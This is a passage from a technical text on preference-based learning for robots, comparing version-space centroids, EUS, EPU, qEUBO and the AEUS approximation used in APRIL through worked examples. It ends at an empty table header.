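Unlike these two methods, the centroid takes into account how the whole version space is distributed. The Bayes point machine, introduced by Herbrich, Graepel and Campbell in 2001, uses this centre of mass as its classifier. There it only approximates a vote among all the consistent classifiers, because a classifier outputs one of two labels, and a label is not linear in the weights. Expected utility is linear in the weights, so the centroid gives a policy's average expected utility over the version space exactly.

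But the centre of mass is hard to compute. Akrour and colleagues regard averages over the version space as intractable when there are many features. They replace the centre of mass with the support vector machine solution, which they describe as the centre of the largest ball. Citing Herbrich and colleagues, they say the approximation is good if the number of dimensions is "not too high". AEUS, their criterion for choosing what to show the expert, relies on this approximation.

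A cone with a flat base shows why the number of dimensions, D, matters. If its height and base radius are both 1, the centre of the largest ball inside it is 0.41 above the base for every D. The centroid is 1/(D + 1) above the base, which is 0.33 in two dimensions, 0.09 in ten and 0.01 in a hundred. It drops because almost all the volume gathers near the base as D grows.

The analytic centre is an alternative to the centroid that takes less computation to find. It is the weight vector with the largest sum of the logarithms of the slacks, where a constraint's slack is the amount by which the vector satisfies it. A logarithm falls without limit as its slack approaches zero, so this keeps the vector away from every boundary. In the example, the slacks are a − 1/3 and 1 − a, and the analytic centre is a = 2/3.

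That result depends on which constraints the robot has listed. The original limit a ≥ 0 became redundant when the person preferred A to V. If the robot never deleted it, a is a third slack, and the analytic centre moves to about 0.74 even though the version space is unchanged. The analytic centre also moves if the person answers the same question twice. The centroid and the centre of the largest ball don't change in either case, because they depend only on the shape of the set.

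### A triangle in which the choice matters

On a line, the midpoint is both the centroid and the centre of the largest ball, so the running example can't tell them apart. Two unknown weights are enough to do so. Suppose the person's answers leave a long, thin triangle with corners at (0, 0), (10, 0) and (0, 1). The answers have determined the second weight much more closely than the first. The robot must choose between a gamble, which is worth the first weight, and a safe option that is worth 1 whatever she wants. (The safe option needs a third feature, whose weight is fixed at 1.)

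| Representative | First weight | Second weight | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary consistent vector | 0 to 10 | 0 to 1 | either |
| Max-margin vector | 0.48 | 0.48 | safe option |
| Centre of the largest ball | 0.48 | 0.48 | safe option |
| Centroid | 3.33 | 0.33 | gamble |
| Analytic centre | 3.33 | 0.33 | gamble |

The max-margin vector in the table is for the case where each side of the triangle comes from one comparison, with feature differences (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (−1/10, −1, 1). The largest ball fits only in the wide end of the triangle, near the origin, where the first weight is small. But 81% of the triangle's area lies where the first weight is above 1. If every point counts equally, a robot that plans for the ball's centre chooses an option worth 1 over one worth 3.33 on average.

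A change of units would reverse that robot's decision. If the designer measures the first feature in units ten times smaller, its weight shrinks by the same factor and the triangle's corners become (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The centre of the largest ball is now (0.29, 0.29), which makes the first weight 2.93 in the original units, so the robot takes the gamble. The max-margin vector keeps its place in the set, because here it gives each of the three answers a utility gap of exactly 1, and changing units doesn't alter utility gaps. With fewer answers than weights, though, the program picks the shortest of many suitable vectors, and which one is shortest can depend on the units. The centroid and the analytic centre don't have this problem, because they move with the set when someone rescales a feature.

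The analytic centre and the centroid coincide in the table only because the set is a triangle with no redundant constraints. If the person repeats the answer that keeps the first weight above zero, the analytic centre moves to (5, 0.25). A robot that used the analytic centre would then prefer the gamble to a safe option worth 4, while one that used the centroid would take the safe option.

The option with the higher expected utility can also be worse under most hypotheses. If the safe option is worth 3, the gamble is better in only 49% of the triangle but still has the higher expected utility.

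### What counts as an even spread

The centroid is the right representative for expected utility under a given measure, but the person's answers don't determine which measure to use. One can weight all values of a equally or all directions of the weight vector (a, 1 − a) equally. Weighting directions equally raised B's challenger part from 25% to 29% of the set. Under that measure, the version space spans angles from 0° at a = 1 to about 63° at a = 1/3, and the average of the unit-length vectors points in the direction where a is about 0.62.

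The length of the vectors also matters, because hypotheses with larger utilities count for more in the average. If the angles are spread evenly but each weight vector is scaled so that its weights sum to one, the average value of a is about 0.63.

All these centroids lie above 1/2, so A remains the best of the original four behaviours. But the measure affects the decision at the site where A and H are impossible. The robot there must choose between B, worth 1 − a, and G, worth a/2. If all values of a count equally, both have an expected utility of 1/3, whereas at a = 0.62, B is worth 0.38 and G only 0.31.

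Lazzati and Metelli investigate a common candidate for a neutral measure, using demonstrations rather than comparisons as data. The robot observes an expert's policy in one environment and must choose a policy in another. A reward function assigns a number to each state-action pair, and the feasible set contains every reward function that would explain the expert's policy. Ramachandran and Amir had proposed giving equal weight to all reward functions whose values all lie between −1 and 1, a set that forms a hypercube.

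This measure gives some policies a larger share than others. In the paper's example, an expert in one location can stay there or move to a second location. The second location also has two actions, neither of which leads away. A deterministic policy picks one action in each location, so there are four. If the expert cares almost as much about the future as about the present, staying is best only if its reward is higher than both rewards at the second location. The three rewards are independent and have the same range, so staying has the highest reward a third of the time. The two policies that stay split this third and get 1/6 each, while the two that move get 1/3 each. Lazzati and Metelli calculate a volume of 8/3 for one of the staying policies, compared with 4 if the hypercube's total volume of 16 were shared equally.

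If the reward depends only on the state, the imbalance can be complete. In one example, an expert can either stay in one of two states or switch to the other. Constantly switching is optimal only if the two states have exactly equal rewards, which has probability zero under a uniform measure over rewards.

Whether this is a bias depends on what the designer wants to be neutral about. Moving is more probable in the first example because it gives the expert a choice between two rewards, and the better of two is likely to beat a single one. Someone who believes that the rewards are independent should expect the expert to move. Lazzati and Metelli want a measure that makes no assumption about which policy the expert will demonstrate, and a uniform measure over rewards is not neutral in that sense. They also prove that the imbalance disappears on average if the environment's transition probabilities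 are drawn uniformly at random and the expert is always optimal.

### Closed-form centroids for demonstrations

To remove the imbalance, Lazzati and Metelli limit the long-run consequences of a reward function instead of the rewards themselves. If the expert's policy is optimal, the reward for taking action x in state s can be written as

r(s, x) = V(s) − γ E[V(next state)] − g(s, x).

V(s) is the total reward the expert can expect from state s onwards, with later rewards discounted by γ. The loss g(s, x) is the reward the expert would lose by taking action x once. It is zero for the expert's own action and never negative for the others. For a given policy, each choice of V and g corresponds to one reward function, but converting V and g to rewards scales volumes by a factor that depends on the policy. Lazzati and Metelli adjust the permitted range of V for each policy to cancel this factor,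 so every deterministic policy corresponds to the same volume of reward functions.

With this measure, the centroid can be computed without sampling. The range of V is symmetric around zero, so V averages to zero and drops out. The average loss is zero for the expert's action and half the upper limit for every other action. Lazzati and Metelli rescale the result and derive similar formulas for two kinds of expert who choose at random. In the table, m is the number of actions and π(x | s) is the probability that the expert takes action x in state s.

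| Model of the expert | Centroid reward for action x in state s |
|---|---|
| Always optimal | 1 if the expert takes x there, 0 if the expert takes another action, 1/m if the expert never visits s |
| Optimal with a bonus for randomness (maximum causal entropy) | log π(x \| s) |
| More likely to choose actions with higher long-run value (Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning) | log π(x \| s), minus the logarithm of the highest action probability in s |

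In a state the expert never visits, any action could be the one the expert would have taken, which explains the value 1/m. The other two formulas assume that the expert visits every state and has at least some minimum probability of taking each action.

None of the formulas contains the environment's transition probabilities, so the robot can estimate the centroid from recorded demonstrations alone. If the expert always acts optimally, the robot needs to observe the expert in each visited state only once. If there are 20 such states and each appears in at least a tenth of the demonstrations, the paper's bound shows that about 60 demonstrations are enough for a 95% chance of recovering the centroid exactly. The bound assumes that each demonstration has at least as many steps as the environment has states.

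Lazzati and Metelli tried the method on a ten-by-ten grid, where an agent could move in four directions or stay put. The new environment reversed the directions, so the action for moving left now moved the agent right. Some runs also made certain cells off limits. In one simulation, the expert moved right for a few steps and then stopped. In the new grid, the robot that planned for the centroid tried to repeat the expert's actions in the states where the expert had taken them. Its policy closely resembled one designed to match how often the expert had taken each action in each state. The main difference was that the centroid gives equal importance to every state the expert visited, regardless of how often. Results were similar for experts who choose at random.

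These simulations illustrate what the policies do, but they don't measure how much the expert would have liked the outcome. Repetition may not always be what the expert would want. For example, an expert who was heading for a cell on the right would use the opposite action in the reversed grid, but the centroid still rewards the old action. The paper also proves that if an always-optimal expert has visited every state and there are no additional constraints, the robot copies the expert's policy in any new environment, however different. Under the third model in the table, the robot also copies the policy that was optimal in the old environment. Lazzati and Metelli acknowledge that Fu and colleagues had already considered the second model's logarithmic reward and found that it could lead to errors in new environments.

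The averaging result still holds, since the policy maximises expected utility under the chosen measure. The measure is neutral about what the expert does in the original environment, but the robot has to act in the new one. An appendix shows that the measure can favour some policies over others there. In a two-state example with both of the measure's size limits set to 1, one of two possible policies in the new environment gets about 40% of the volume instead of half.

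The closed formulas don't work for a robot that learns from comparisons. They depend on the shape of the sets that demonstrations produce, but comparisons produce intersections of half-spaces, which can have almost any shape. The robot still has to estimate the centroid by sampling or replace it with something easier to compute.

### A representative from outside the set

Lazzati and Metelli show in their paper on robustness that requiring a representative weight vector to lie inside the version space can increase a robot's worst possible loss. The requirement seems natural because a vector outside the set contradicts something the person said. If the version space is convex, its centroid and the centre of the largest ball inside it always meet this requirement.

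They look for the reward function whose largest loss, over all the rewards that fit the data, is as small as possible, and call it the Chebyshev centre of the feasible set. (Other authors use this name for the centre of the largest ball inside a set, which is a different point.) This centre can lie outside the feasible set. In one example, the loss is the largest difference between corresponding weights, and the feasible set is a solid with corners at (1, 1, 1), (−1, 1, 1), (1, −1, 1) and (1, 1, −1). Every weight is 1 at some corners and −1 at another, so only (0, 0, 0) is within 1 of all of them. The weights of every point in the set add up to at least 1, so (0, 0, 0) lies outside it. The centroid, (1/2, 1/2, 1/2), is 1.5 away from three of the corners.

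In a second example, about planning, an agent chooses once among three actions. The actions are worth 1, 0 and 1/2 under one hypothesis and 0, 1 and 1/2 under the other, and any mixture of the two hypotheses is also possible. These are the utilities of A, B and H in the running example before the person has answered any questions. Taking the third action limits the loss to 1/2, but no reward in the feasible set makes it the only best action. All three actions tie at the midpoint, and everywhere else the first or the second is best. To make a planner choose the third action reliably, the designer has to give it a reward that the data rule out, such as one that values the third action above both of the others.

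This works because each action in that example has its own reward. But in the running example, H is a mixture of A and B, so no weights can make it the only best behaviour, even outside the version space. A robot that prefers H for its guaranteed utility of 1/2 can't express that preference through any single weight vector, and has to work with the version space itself.

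## Valuing a behaviour by what the person would select

A robot that plans for the centroid gives no value to offering the person a choice. The expected utility of selection (EUS) measures that value. It is the average, over the version space, of the utility of whichever shown behaviour she would prefer. For a candidate with feature vector u and an incumbent with feature vector v,

EUS(u, v) = E[ max(w · u, w · v) ].

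The maximum is inside the average because the person knows what she likes and the robot doesn't. Under each weight vector she might have, she would pick the better of the two behaviours, and the robot averages the value of her pick over all those vectors.

The criterion comes from online recommendation, where a system shows a customer a short list of products and she picks one. Viappiani and Boutilier (2010), in *Optimal Bayesian Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Choice Query Sets*, studied how to choose such a list when her preferences are not known with certainty. Price and Messinger had already used the same quantity, calling it expected maximum. Akrour and colleagues applied the criterion to robots, where the list has two entries, the incumbent and the new demonstration.

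### The two parts of the average

If p is the probability of the challenger part, where the candidate beats the incumbent, the average splits in two:

EUS(u, v) = p · E[w · u | u wins] + (1 − p) · E[w · v | v wins].

Each average covers only the weight vectors in its own part, so the robot must multiply it by that part's probability. Suppose there are 100 equally likely weight vectors and the incumbent is worth 1 under all of them. One candidate is worth 10 under a single weight vector and 0 under the others. A second candidate is worth 2 under 50 weight vectors and 0 under the rest. Their EUS values are 1.09 and 1.5. Without the probabilities, the sums would be 11 and 3, and the robot would show the first candidate instead of the second.

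Akrour and colleagues write the two-part form as a sum of two expectations, without a separate factor for the probability of each part. This matches the definition only if each expectation is an integral over its part of the version space, because such an integral already includes that part's probability.

In the running example, A is the incumbent and all values of a between 1/3 and 1 count equally. B wins when a is below 1/2, which has probability 1/4. In that range a averages 5/12, so B is worth 7/12 on average. A wins otherwise, and is then worth 3/4 on average. This gives

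EUS(B, A) = 1/4 × 7/12 + 3/4 × 3/4 = 17/24.

The person would also select H in the same range, but H is worth only 1/2 there, so its EUS is 1/4 × 1/2 + 3/4 × 3/4 = 11/16. The robot should therefore show B, even though B's expected utility is 1/3 and H's is 1/2. B's low value when a is large does not matter, because the person would then choose A.

B leads H under the uniform measure, and no other weighting of the hypotheses would put H ahead, because B is worth at least as much as H wherever H beats A.

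### What the answer is worth

EUS counts only the behaviours on show. After hearing the answer, though, the robot is free to perform something else. If the person prefers H to A, the robot learns that a is below 1/2 and should perform B, which she has not seen. The expected posterior utility (EPU) takes this into account:

EPU(u, v) = p · (highest expected utility of any behaviour, if she picks u) + (1 − p) · (highest expected utility of any behaviour, if she picks v).

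The expected value of information is the EPU minus the highest expected utility the robot can obtain without asking. In the example, that highest utility is 2/3, from A.

| Shown alongside A | Expected utility of the candidate | Chance that she picks it | EUS | EPU | Expected value of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 1/3 | 1/4 | 17/24 | 17/24 | 1/24 |
| H | 1/2 | 1/4 | 11/16 | 17/24 | 1/24 |
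| V | 1/6 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0 |

B and H have the same EPU because both comparisons cut the version space at a = 1/2 and so lead to the same later decisions. B's EUS equals its EPU because the robot would in any case perform whichever of A and B the person picked.

A comparison can split the version space evenly and still be worth nothing. Suppose the person compares B with G, where G spends half its time in state 1 and half in the neutral state. Her answer cuts the range in half at a = 2/3. If she prefers G, a averages 5/6 and A is the best choice. If she prefers B, a averages 1/2, and A, B and H tie for best. A is optimal after either answer, so the EPU stays at 2/3 and the value of information is zero.

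### Expected improvement

A related criterion, expected improvement, is common in Bayesian optimisation, a family of methods for finding the best design when each trial is expensive. It averages the amount by which a candidate exceeds a benchmark b, and counts any shortfall as zero:

EI(u) = E[ max(w · u − b, 0) ].

Brochu and colleagues used it in 2008 to help people find good settings for rendering an image. As Akrour and colleagues describe the method, the system shows one candidate at a time, and the user ranks it against the earlier ones. The system then searches a finite sample for the candidate with the largest expected improvement over the current best.

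Expected improvement depends heavily on the benchmark b. *qEUBO* (Astudillo, Lin and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2010 version for designing animations, in which b is fixed at the incumbent's expected utility. In the running example, b would be 2/3. B is never worth more than 2/3 and H never more than 1/2, so both have an expected improvement of zero and the robot has no reason to ask. Yet there is a one-in-four chance that the person prefers B to A. The fixed benchmark does not reflect this chance because A is worth much less than 2/3 under the hypotheses that favour B.

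If the robot instead subtracts the incumbent's utility under the same weight vector, the result is EUS minus a constant:

E[ max(w · u − w · v, 0) ] = EUS(u, v) − E[w · v].

For a given incumbent, this version ranks candidates exactly as EUS does. It gives 1/24 for B and 1/48 for H. Astudillo and colleagues point out that Nielsen and colleagues' 2014 method for personalising hearing aids works this way, comparing each new setting with the one the user most recently preferred.

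### States the robot has not tried

EUS also gives the robot a reason to try states it has never visited. Suppose the weight of a new state is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1, the incumbent is worth 0, and a candidate would spend its whole run in the new state. The candidate's expected utility is also 0, so a robot that compares expected utilities has no reason to prefer either. But the person would select the candidate if the weight were positive, which has probability 1/2, and a positive weight averages 1/2. Otherwise the person would keep the incumbent. The EUS is therefore 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 0 = 1/4.

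The 2011 method rewarded new states with a separate bonus, and its designers had to choose how to weight that bonus against estimated utility. With EUS, the advantage of trying a new state depends on how good the incumbent is. For an incumbent worth c, with c between 0 and 1, the new state raises EUS above c by (1 − c)²/4. That is 1/4 when c is 0, 1/16 when c is 1/2 and 0 when c is 1.

The size of this advantage depends on the designer's limits on the weights, since the person's answers contain no information about the new state. If the limits were −2 and 2, the advantage over an incumbent worth 0 would double to 1/2. EUS also leaves out any harm done by the demonstration itself. If the new state turns out to have weight −1, the person rejects the behaviour and the calculation includes no loss, which is reasonable if the run was only dull but not if it damaged the robot.

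### Why the best set to show is also the best question

Viappiani and Boutilier (2020), in *On the Equivalence of Optimal Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Query Sets*, prove that a set of k options that maximises expected utility of selection (EUS) also maximises expected posterior utility (EPU), if the person answers without error and the robot may choose any option in the set. Under these conditions, showing her good options does not conflict with asking her an informative question.

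The EPU of a set is never lower than its EUS, because after hearing the answer the robot can always perform the option that the person picked. It does something else only if that has a higher expected utility.

The next step gives a bound in the other direction. The robot replaces each option in the set with the behaviour that would be best if the person selected that option. The EUS of the new set is at least the EPU of the old one. When the person answers from the old set, the robot uses her answer to choose one of the replacements. She can't do worse by choosing among them herself, because she knows her own preferences.

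Now let S be any set, T(S) the set after the replacements, and S* the set with the highest EUS. Then

EPU(S) ≤ EUS(T(S)) ≤ EUS(S*) ≤ EPU(S*).

Therefore, no set is a better question than S*. Substituting S* for S shows that the EUS and EPU of S* are equal. In the running example, the replacement step changes the pair A and H to A and B. This raises EUS from 11/16 to 17/24, the EPU of A and H.

Viappiani and Boutilier illustrate the result with four laptops. A customer is equally likely to care only about processor speed or only about battery life. The two moderate laptops have the highest expected utility, 0.55 each, but as a pair their EUS is only 0.6. The two extreme laptops have an expected utility of 0.525 each, but their EUS is 1, because each kind of customer would find one of them ideal. Every pair has an EPU of 1, since any answer reveals which kind of customer she is, so EUS is needed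 to identify the pair that is also worth buying from. In *Recommendation Sets and Choice Queries* (2011), Viappiani and Boutilier summed up the result as the absence of any trade-off between exploration and exploitation. They have a parallel result for minimax regret.

The theorem doesn't fully cover a robot that must always include the incumbent. Suppose V is the only behaviour the person has seen and a could still be anywhere between 0 and 1. Showing A with V gives an EUS of 7/12 and an EPU of 13/18. Showing G with V gives an EUS of 3/8 but an EPU of 3/4, because G and V split the range at 1/2. So the best behaviour to offer is A, but the best question is G. If the robot could replace V as well, it would show A and B, for which the EUS and EPU are both 3/4.

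### Building the set one option at a time

The theorem saves a lot of computation. To find the best pair among n behaviours by EPU, a robot has to work out the best decision after each possible answer to each question, and the time this takes grows with the cube of n. With EUS, the time grows with the square of n, because the robot doesn't need to search for a later decision.

A greedy search is even faster. It starts with the behaviour that has the highest expected utility and repeatedly adds the behaviour that raises EUS the most, so its running time grows linearly with n. This works well because EUS is submodular, meaning an option never adds more to a set than to a smaller set contained in it. Under any one weight vector, a new option adds only the amount by which it beats the best option already in the set, and this amount cannot increase as the set grows. Averaging over the version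 space preserves submodularity.

For submodular functions, a classic theorem guarantees that a greedy search for a set of k items reaches at least 1 − ((k − 1)/k)^k of the maximum, which is 75% for a pair and about 63% for very large sets. With the laptops, greedy search starts with a moderate model, adds an extreme one and reaches an EUS of 0.8 out of a possible 1. Percentages of the maximum make sense only if no utility is negative, and adding the same amount to every utility would change them.

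A robot that looks for the best partner for its incumbent performs the second step of this greedy search. If the incumbent has the highest expected utility, the 75% guarantee applies. For any other incumbent with non-negative utility, the resulting pair has at least half the EUS of the best pair, by the same argument. But the greedy search still assumes that the robot can list its policies and average over the version space, so Akrour and colleagues use the approximation AEUS instead.

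### When the person can pick the wrong option

Viappiani and Boutilier also examine how much of these results still holds if the person makes mistakes. In their constant model, she picks each inferior option with the same small probability. In their logistic model, mistakes are more likely when the options are close in utility, and a parameter γ measures her reliability. When two options differ in utility by 1/γ, she picks the worse one about 27% of the time.

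| Model of her mistakes | Is the set with the highest EUS also the best question? | Guarantee for greedy choice of a pair |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | 75% of the maximum |
| Constant | Yes, among sets of up to the chosen size | About 37% on average, with a randomised version of the search |
| Logistic | Nearly: for pairs, its EPU is within 0.28/γ of the highest | 75%, less 0.28/γ as a share of the highest error-free EUS |

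The loss of 0.28/γ is small compared with the person's precision. If two options differed by that amount, she would pick the worse one 43% of the time. In an example with five products and very unreliable answers (γ = 1), the best pair to recommend and the best pair to ask about differ. But using the recommended pair as the question lowers EPU by only 0.015, far less than the maximum loss of 0.28.

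Mistakes also make long lists risky, because each weak option is another the person might pick by accident. In a simulation with 187 rental flats and logistic choice errors, the expected utility of selection (EUS) of the greedy list peaked at eight flats and then slowly declined.

### From weight vectors to unknown functions

Preferential Bayesian optimisation applies the same idea without assuming that utility is a weighted sum of features. It models a person's utility as a Gaussian process, which gives the utility of each possible design a bell-shaped distribution and treats the utilities of similar designs as correlated. *Preference Exploration for Efficient Bayesian Optimization with Multiple Outcomes* (2022) defines the expected utility of the best option, or EUBO, as the expected maximum of the utilities of two options. Astudillo and colleagues extended it to q options and named it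 qEUBO. If answers contain no errors, qEUBO is identical to EUS.

For two options with average utilities m₁ and m₂, there is a closed formula. Let d be m₁ − m₂ and s the standard deviation of the difference between the two utilities. Then

EUBO = m₁Φ(d/s) + m₂Φ(−d/s) + sφ(d/s),

where Φ and φ are the cumulative probability and the density of the standard normal distribution. If both averages equal m, this comes to about m + 0.4s. A pair therefore scores well if both options are promising and the robot is unsure which is better.

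Astudillo and colleagues tested qEUBO on six problems with four to seven dimensions, including the design of a car cab, preferences among 100 kinds of sushi, and an animation that should look like fire. After some random questions, each method chose 150 more, which a simulated person answered with a moderate error rate. The researchers scored each method by how far its top-rated design fell short of the true optimum. With two options per question, qEUBO did best on every problem except the car cab. With four options, it needed fewer questions to reach the same quality. For the fire problem, the researchers fitted a model to 100 comparisons by real people and used the model to answer the questions, so the tests don't show how people respond to the questions qEUBO selects.

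Expected improvement often kept pace at first and then stalled. It measures progress against a fixed number, so it assigns little value to showing the incumbent again once the incumbent's value is well known. Repeating a design reveals little when each trial returns a score, but when the only data are comparisons, a new design has to be compared with something good. *Preferential Bayesian Optimization with Crash Feedback* (2026) notes that uncertainty remains high even at designs the person has already judged, because nobody has measured their utility directly. Astudillo and colleagues prove that on some problems expected improvement never closes the gap to the best option, however many questions the person answers.

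This failure may be less common than the proof suggests. In *Knowledge Gradient for Preference Learning*, Wu and Gardner (2026) tested a refined version of expected improvement on six functions with two to seven dimensions. They found it competitive with EUBO, although it was not designed for comparisons.

Wu and Gardner's main contribution is an exact formula for the expected value of information when answers contain errors (the "knowledge gradient" in Bayesian optimisation), which earlier work had treated as too hard to compute. They set the error rate among the best 1% of designs to 10% in one series of tests and 30% in another. The exact criterion beat EUBO and the other methods on all but one function in the 10% series and was competitive in the 30% series. In a separate case with no errors, EUBO came slightly closer to the optimum, with a shortfall of 0.0182 against 0.0191. The exact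 criterion was still computed as if answers could be wrong, so it avoided comparing designs that were close together. EUBO compared such designs, which helped refine its best estimate.

When answers contain errors, EUBO is not in general a lower bound on the EPU, although Wu and Gardner describe it as one. If the person answered at random, comparing A with B would teach the robot nothing, so the EPU would be 2/3, but EUBO would still be 17/24. For logistic errors, Astudillo and colleagues prove a lower bound that subtracts from EUBO an amount that grows with the error rate.

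Two other studies test how much the choice of criterion matters in practice. *LILO* (2025), which combines Bayesian optimisation with feedback in ordinary language, compared several ways of choosing questions and found only a slight advantage for qEUBO. Erarslan, Sevilla Salcedo and colleagues (2025), in *Consecutive Preferential Bayesian Optimization*, object that qEUBO requires at least two new designs for every question, which is wasteful if each one is expensive to make. They instead compare each new design with the previous one, and let the person say that she can't tell the difference. They report clearly better results than EUBO when designs are costly or when 10 to 20% of answers express indifference. The gains don't come from the comparison format alone, because their method also chooses questions by how much the answer would reveal about the highest achievable utility.

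The same limit applies to a robot, because it has to perform every behaviour it shows. *Local Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (2026), which includes tests on choosing robot-style control policies, also compares each new point with an incumbent in most of its methods. Forty demonstrations then yield 39 answers, whereas showing a fresh pair each time would yield 20. However, the robot can no longer choose both options freely, and the equivalence of EUS and EPU depends on that freedom.

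### One question at a time

Both EUS and EPU treat the next question as if it were the last, which can be a mistake when the robot has several questions left. Suppose a person likes exactly one of four states, and time spent there is worth 1. The probabilities that it is state 1, 2, 3 or 4 are 30%, 30%, 20% and 20%. She must pick one behaviour in each comparison, and picks at random if she likes neither.

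Maximising EUS leads the robot to compare a run spent entirely in state 1 with one spent entirely in state 2, a pair with an EUS of 0.6. After a second question chosen the same way, the robot's expected utility is 0.8. It could instead start by comparing a run split between states 1 and 2 with one split between states 3 and 4. This pair's EUS and EPU are both only 0.5, but the answer leaves just two states, and a second question shows which of them she likes, so the expected utility rises to 1. The one-step method needs a third question to reach 1.

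Viappiani and Boutilier say that optimising the value of information over a whole sequence of questions is feasible only in simple cases. The number of possible futures multiplies with each question, since every answer leads to a different version space. They also note that customers can leave at any time. If the robot doesn't know whether it will get another answer, treating each question as the last is less of a mistake.

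When answers contain no errors, the one-step approach can also always find a question with positive value while there is still something useful to learn. If the behaviour with the highest expected utility might not be the person's favourite, the robot can pair it with one the person might prefer. That pair's EUS is higher than the expected utility of either behaviour alone, so the question has positive value. Errors weaken this guarantee. In Viappiani and Boutilier's example with very unreliable answers, five of the ten possible pairs have no value as a single question, because one such answer can't change the recommendation, although several together might.

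Astudillo and colleagues give a long-run guarantee that does allow for errors. If the number of options is finite and some further conditions hold, the expected shortfall from the best option tends to zero faster than 1/n, where n is the number of questions. The conditions can be met if the person has the same chance of error, below one half, on every question. But this guarantee concerns large n, and Akrour and colleagues want a competent policy after a couple of dozen answers. The experiments don't show whether planning ahead would help either, because the methods that qEUBO outperformed also choose their questions without planning ahead.

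## The APRIL approximation and its tests

EUS is easy to compute for a robot with four behaviours and one unknown weight. In 2012, Akrour and colleagues wanted to use it for robots with hundreds of unknown weights and no list of behaviours to choose from. Their algorithm, APRIL (Active Preference-learning based Reinforcement Learning), splits the version space as EUS does, but solves an optimisation problem for each part instead of averaging over it. The resulting criterion is the approximate expected utility of selection (AEUS).

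### Why EUS could not be used directly

An online shop can apply EUS directly because it knows the features of every laptop in its catalogue. A robot chooses among settings of a neural network, but the person's preferences concern the behaviour that a setting produces. To show the person the behaviour with the highest EUS, the robot would have to work backwards from a feature vector to parameters that generate it. Akrour and colleagues point out that this requires inverting a model of how the robot and its surroundings behave, and no such model is available in swarm robotics.

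The robot also can't rely on improving its policy in small steps, because the map from parameters to behaviour is not smooth. RiverSwim, a toy problem that Akrour and colleagues analysed in 2011, shows why. A robot starts at the left end of a row of states and should reach the right end. Its policy lists one move, left or right, for each state. If all the moves are "right", the robot reaches the goal. Changing the first move to "left" keeps it at the start for the whole run. If the robot turns back at the fourth state, changing any later move has no effect, because the robot never gets that far. A version with 16 cells and four possible moves has over four billion policies, but the robot's features can distinguish only 6,334 behaviours.

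The robot therefore has to try parameters and observe the behaviour they produce. The 2011 method used an evolution strategy, which makes random changes to the best parameters so far and keeps the changes that help. In the maze experiment, the robot ran ten rounds of seven variants, scoring them with its own criterion, before it showed the expert a run. She therefore saw one run for about every 70 that the robot made by itself. APRIL changes the criterion that guides this search.

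The second obstacle is computing averages over the version space, which Akrour and colleagues considered intractable when there are many features. Each trajectory the robot considers splits the version space in a different place, so EUS needs two new averages for each one.

### Features from the robot's own log

The robot defines its sensori-motor states while it runs. At each time step, it compares its current list of sensor and motor values with the stored lists that represent states. If the current list differs from every stored list by more than a threshold ε in at least one entry, it becomes a new state. With ε set to 0.45, the maze robot found fewer than 1,000 states.

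A smaller ε separates more situations, but it also creates more weights to learn. If the readings vary in three independent ways, halving ε can multiply the number of states by eight. The number of states also depends on the robot's surroundings. Akrour and colleagues note that a robot in an empty arena has only one state to visit. All its trajectories would have the same feature vector, so it could learn nothing from comparing them.

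This description of behaviour can be longer than the list of parameters. The maze robot's network had only 121 parameters, while the number of states could approach 1,000.

### Two vectors in place of two averages

Let u be the feature vector of one trajectory from the candidate policy, and v that of the incumbent. The robot computes AEUS in four steps:

1. It adds the constraint "u beats v" to the person's answers and solves the ranking support vector machine. The solution w⁺ is a max-margin vector for the challenger part. The robot also keeps the objective value F(w⁺), the quantity that the program minimises.
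2. It replaces the added constraint with its reverse, "v beats u", and solves again. This gives w⁻ and F(w⁻) for the rest of the version space.
3. It divides the candidate's utility under w⁺ by F(w⁺), divides the incumbent's utility under w⁻ by F(w⁻), and adds the two results.
4. It repeats these steps for several trajectories of the same policy and takes the average.

As a formula,

AEUS(π) = E[ (w⁺ · u) / F(w⁺) + (w⁻ · v) / F(w⁻) ],

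where the average is over the trajectories u that policy π generates.

Splitting the version space removes the maximum in EUS, so a single vector can represent each part. In the challenger part the person always selects u, so her average utility there is exactly u's utility at the centroid of that part. The first approximation replaces the centroid with the max-margin vector. For the second, Akrour and colleagues estimate each part's probability as 1/F, where F is the program's objective value. If a part is thin, no weight vector in it satisfies every constraint with much room to spare, so only a long vector reaches the required utility gaps, and F is high.

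Herbrich, Graepel and Campbell argue in *Robust Bayes Point Machines* that the centre of mass may be better than the max-margin vector when the version space is elongated or irregular. This is a concern for AEUS because, when a candidate rarely beats the incumbent, the part of the version space where it wins is only a thin slice.

### What the inverse objective measures

If the program needs no slack, F(w) is ½‖w‖² and the smallest utility gap under w is exactly 1. Let ŵ be the same vector shortened to length one. Its smallest utility gap is ρ = 1/‖w‖, which is the margin. Each term of AEUS can then be rewritten as

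(w · u) / F(w) = 2(w · u) / ‖w‖² = 2ρ(ŵ · u),

so each term is twice the margin times the utility under a unit-length vector.

The rewritten formula shows that AEUS in effect weights each part by its margin. The inverse objective is proportional to the square of the margin, but the vector for a thin part is also longer, which raises every utility computed with it and cancels one factor of the margin.

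A margin is only a rough substitute for a probability. If a part becomes narrower in one direction only, its share of the version space and its margin shrink at about the same rate. But if a narrow cone in ten dimensions becomes half as wide in every direction, its share falls to about 1/512 of what it was, while its margin halves. The margin also depends on how far apart the two behaviours are. Halving the difference between u and v leaves the split unchanged but can reduce the margin on both sides.

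The two weights don't have to add up to one either, so the size of an AEUS score has no direct meaning. The robot can only use the scores to rank candidates.

### The running example

The two informative features are the shares of time spent in states 1 and 2, so A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1), H = (1/2, 1/2) and V = (0, 1/2). The person has preferred A to V, which adds the constraint w · (1, −1/2) ≥ 1 to the support vector machine. A is the incumbent.

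To evaluate B, the robot first adds "B beats A", which requires w₂ − w₁ ≥ 1. The shortest vector that satisfies both constraints is (3, 4). Its objective value is ½(9 + 16) = 12.5, and B is worth 4 with these weights, so the first term is 4/12.5 = 0.32. The robot then replaces that constraint with "A beats B", which requires w₁ − w₂ ≥ 1. The shortest vector is now (0.8, −0.4), with an objective value of 0.4. A is worth 0.8 with these weights, so the second term is 0.8/0.4 = 2. B's AEUS is 2.32.

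| Candidate | w⁺ | F(w⁺) | Candidate's term | w⁻ | F(w⁻) | Incumbent's term | AEUS | EUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
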